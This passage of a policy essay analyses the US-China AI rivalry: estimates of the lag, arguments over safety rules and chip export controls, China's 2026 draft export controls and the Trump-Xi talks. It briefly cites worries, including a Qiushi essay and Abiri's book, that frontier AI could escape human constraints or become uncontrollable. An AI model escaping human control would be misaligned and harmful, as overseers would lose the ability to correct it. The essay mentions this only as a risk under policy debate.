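Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese government, but his argument is weaker when applied to Chinese companies. He and Loke overrate Chinese models when they write that Z.ai's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the Western frontier in 2024. The mistake only slightly weakens their argument, because the quality of a country's models is a separate question from what its leaders want.

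A false belief that the United States and China are racing could lead them to start. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. So far, American policy has given China mixed evidence of this. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which it would not have done if it put winning above everything else.

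### How the rivalry looks from China

Chinese officials present the country's rise as a recovery. Xi Jinping's central slogan, "national rejuvenation", implies that China is regaining a position it once held, and Needham's history of Chinese science partly supports this. In the official account, foreign restrictions are an obstacle to that recovery, and self-reliance is the way to overcome them. The comparison with Sputnik fits this account badly because it treats a Chinese success as a sudden shock and puts China in the position of the Soviet Union, which later collapsed.

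*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts as saying that China, which once relied on imported technology, now both imports and exports it.

Chinese developers have often been more modest. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than a year or two of time. He thought China would remain a follower unless that changed. This is close to the leadership assumption, except that Liang believed China could change. According to a second-hand report in IT Brief New Zealand, he has also said that money was never DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen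 team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

Liang and Lin know their own models better than any outsider, so their caution is worth taking seriously. But modesty can also be useful, because a company that complains of a chip shortage strengthens its case for help from Beijing and looks less threatening to Washington.

Official Chinese language about the dangers of AI has become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is not a policy, but it is evidence against the claim, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke often hear in American debates, that there is little discussion of AI risk in China.

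### No slowing down because China is close

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it restrained American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, had warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

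The argument has four premises:

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States.
2. Safety rules would slow American companies enough to let it.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Being overtaken would be worse than the harm that the rules prevent.

A short lag supports only the claim that China is close. Whether a rule would let China overtake the United States depends on how the delay it causes compares with the lag. If the lag is four to eight months, an extra month of safety testing would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. That is a real loss, but the United States would still be ahead, and researchers could work on the next model while testers examined the last one. A rule that stopped training for a year would cause a delay longer than the whole lag, and could let China overtake.

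Those who claim that China would not slow down assume that its behaviour is fixed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the Chinese government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and that in 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI worldwide. These steps do not prove that China would match an American slowdown. The US government could find out only by negotiating, and it would need a way to check that China complied with any agreement.

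Even if China would carry on regardless, a rule could be worth having. Its benefits exceed its costs if:

fall in risk of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > rise in risk of being overtaken × harm of being overtaken

The lag affects only one of these four quantities, the rise in the risk of being overtaken, so two people can agree that China is six months behind and still disagree completely about safety rules. Under the dominance doctrine, the harm of being overtaken is enormous, but an AI powerful enough to defeat every rival would also be exceptionally dangerous if its makers lost control. People who use the doctrine to argue against safety rules have to count both harms.

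### Room for safety because America is ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He said that once AI began to improve itself, the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety, and could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. This argument depends on China being far behind, unlike the argument against slowing down, which depends on China being close. Both lead to the conclusion that the United States should stay ahead.

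If the United States led China by six months and paused for three, it would still be three months ahead, assuming China kept up its pace. The lead would shrink by less if Chinese companies depended heavily on distillation, because they would run out of better models to learn from. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the political case for the United States racing to build superintelligence first. They argue that China might attack to stop the United States from winning, and that a US monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America. They also find little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safe.

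Another difficulty is that the lead over China belongs mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. If Anthropic paused for three months, it would lose ground to OpenAI long before it had to worry about Moonshot. The two companies could use the national lead to pause only if they stopped together, which would require an agreement between them or a government rule. Aschenbrenner's argument for staying ahead therefore depends on the kind of restraint that Sacks rejects.

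### Opposite lags, the same chip policy

American officials and analysts have argued for strict chip controls both on the grounds that China is close behind in AI and on the grounds that it is far behind. If it is close, they argue, the United States must tighten the controls before China catches up. If it is far behind, the controls are working and should continue. The Reuters report on AsiaOne combines both ideas in one sentence, crediting the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead and adding that Chinese companies are finding ways round them. At a debate at Johns Hopkins University, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund used Liang's complaint about chips as evidence that the controls give America an advantage.

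Opponents of the controls can also argue their case whether China is close or far behind. If China is close, they can say the controls have failed and only cost American companies sales. If it is far behind in chips, they can say that selling it American chips keeps it dependent on them. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own.

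| Policy | Argument from a short lag | Argument from a long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety rules | China would overtake a country that slowed down | Rules would put a valuable lead at risk |
| More safety rules | The lead will not last, so it is not worth the danger | America can afford the time |
| Tighter chip controls | China will soon catch up without them | The controls are working |
| Looser chip controls | The controls have failed | Sales keep China dependent on American chips |

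The same lag can be used to argue for every policy, so it is not a reason to choose one over another. The effect of chip controls is the difference between the lag with them and the lag without them, which cannot be worked out from the lag with them alone, however long or short it is. In the earlier illustration, a sevenfold American advantage in compute gave a lag of about ten months. If lifting the controls cut that advantage to fourfold, the lag would fall to about seven months, which would mean the controls add about three months.

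### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the race seriously and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its supporters' promises of a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The figures come from Stanford HAI's 2025 report and are based on Arena scores, in which percentage differences mean little. Measuring the lag in months supports his argument better, because each American advance has given only a short lead. But American companies have kept renewing that lead with new models.

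Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation, because companies then know what the law requires. His main example is the car industry, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese electric-car maker BYD. Much of the research he cites also concerns environmental rules, and one review found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because emissions standards created customers for electric cars, while a requirement to test a language model for dangerous abilities does not obviously create customers for a new product.

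On security, Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, and biological weapons easier to develop later. Eventually, he expects it to lead companies to release AGI that nobody can control. His title refers to the danger that all countries face if each drops its safeguards to keep up with the others. A country that fears Chinese misuse of AI also has to consider what anyone could do with an unsafe American model.

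The best reply is that even a temporary lead can improve security. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. With a stronger model, defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have a model able to exploit them. A few months may be enough for important systems, if American companies renew the lead with each generation of models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a temporary lead might become durable if AI starts to speed up its own development.

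This is a good answer to Abiri's point that advantages disappear in months, but it is an argument for leadership, not for deregulation. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from attackers by offering it only to selected organisations and delaying its public release. A company can use a lead for defence only if it is willing to restrict access to its models. Abiri and those who value leadership therefore need to disagree only about rules whose damage to the lead outweighs their gain in safety, and nobody has measured which rules those are.

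### Who gains from each version

American AI companies gain support when AI development is framed as a race with China. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls this framing a "critical asset" that brings them government patronage. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Such companies also have good access to lawmakers. Leach found that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

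Military suppliers and investors benefit too. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI, whose head warned Congress about Chinese spending, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had said America needed to build.

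Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win but recommend opposite chip policies. Anthropic supports strict export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, thinks America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position is easier to predict from its business than from any estimate of how far Chinese AI trails American AI, although Anthropic's view also fits its founders' long-standing concern with safety.

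Critics of race framing also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has close links with Anthropic. The Chinese government would benefit if Americans decided there was no race and relaxed chip controls, but Chinese chipmakers gain from a rivalry that makes self-reliance urgent.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. This fits poorly with the leadership assumption, because a country that only follows has little reason to keep its technology from others.

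The draft would ban 14 technologies from export and require permission for 26. According to Global Times, the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or essential government work. Other entries cover ways of designing AI chips in stacked layers. The restrictions would apply to Chinese companies that deploy a controlled model on computers abroad, but not to foreigners who use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out, before public consultation closed on 15 November.

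The proposal followed months of discussion. In July, Reuters had reported that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Trivium China, a research firm, noted at the time that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the US.

Reuters links the draft to the rivalry with Washington, while Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not aimed at any country. The contents suggest several motives. Twelve of the technologies concern solar power, where China has an obvious lead to protect. A ban on exporting models trained on state secrets would make sense even if the models were mediocre. The commerce ministry also said it wanted to prevent the misuse of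 technology such as systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft is therefore good evidence that Beijing thinks it has AI technology worth protecting, but weak evidence that this technology is better than America's.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

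They took similar positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails. Bessent gave the clearest account of an agreement the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

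At both meetings the Chinese president asked for limits and the American president objected, although someone who assumes that the West leads would expect the United States to propose the rules and China to accept or resist them. A country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, so asking for limits does not make China the more responsible of the two. But the US government evidently thinks China is capable enough for its consent to matter.

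The talks are also a partial test of the idea that the two countries are in a race. Governments that expected the winner to dominate the world would be reluctant to accept any limit that might make them lose. The military agreement, as Bessent describes it, restricts how armed forces use AI but not how fast companies develop it, so neither country has yet agreed to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad.
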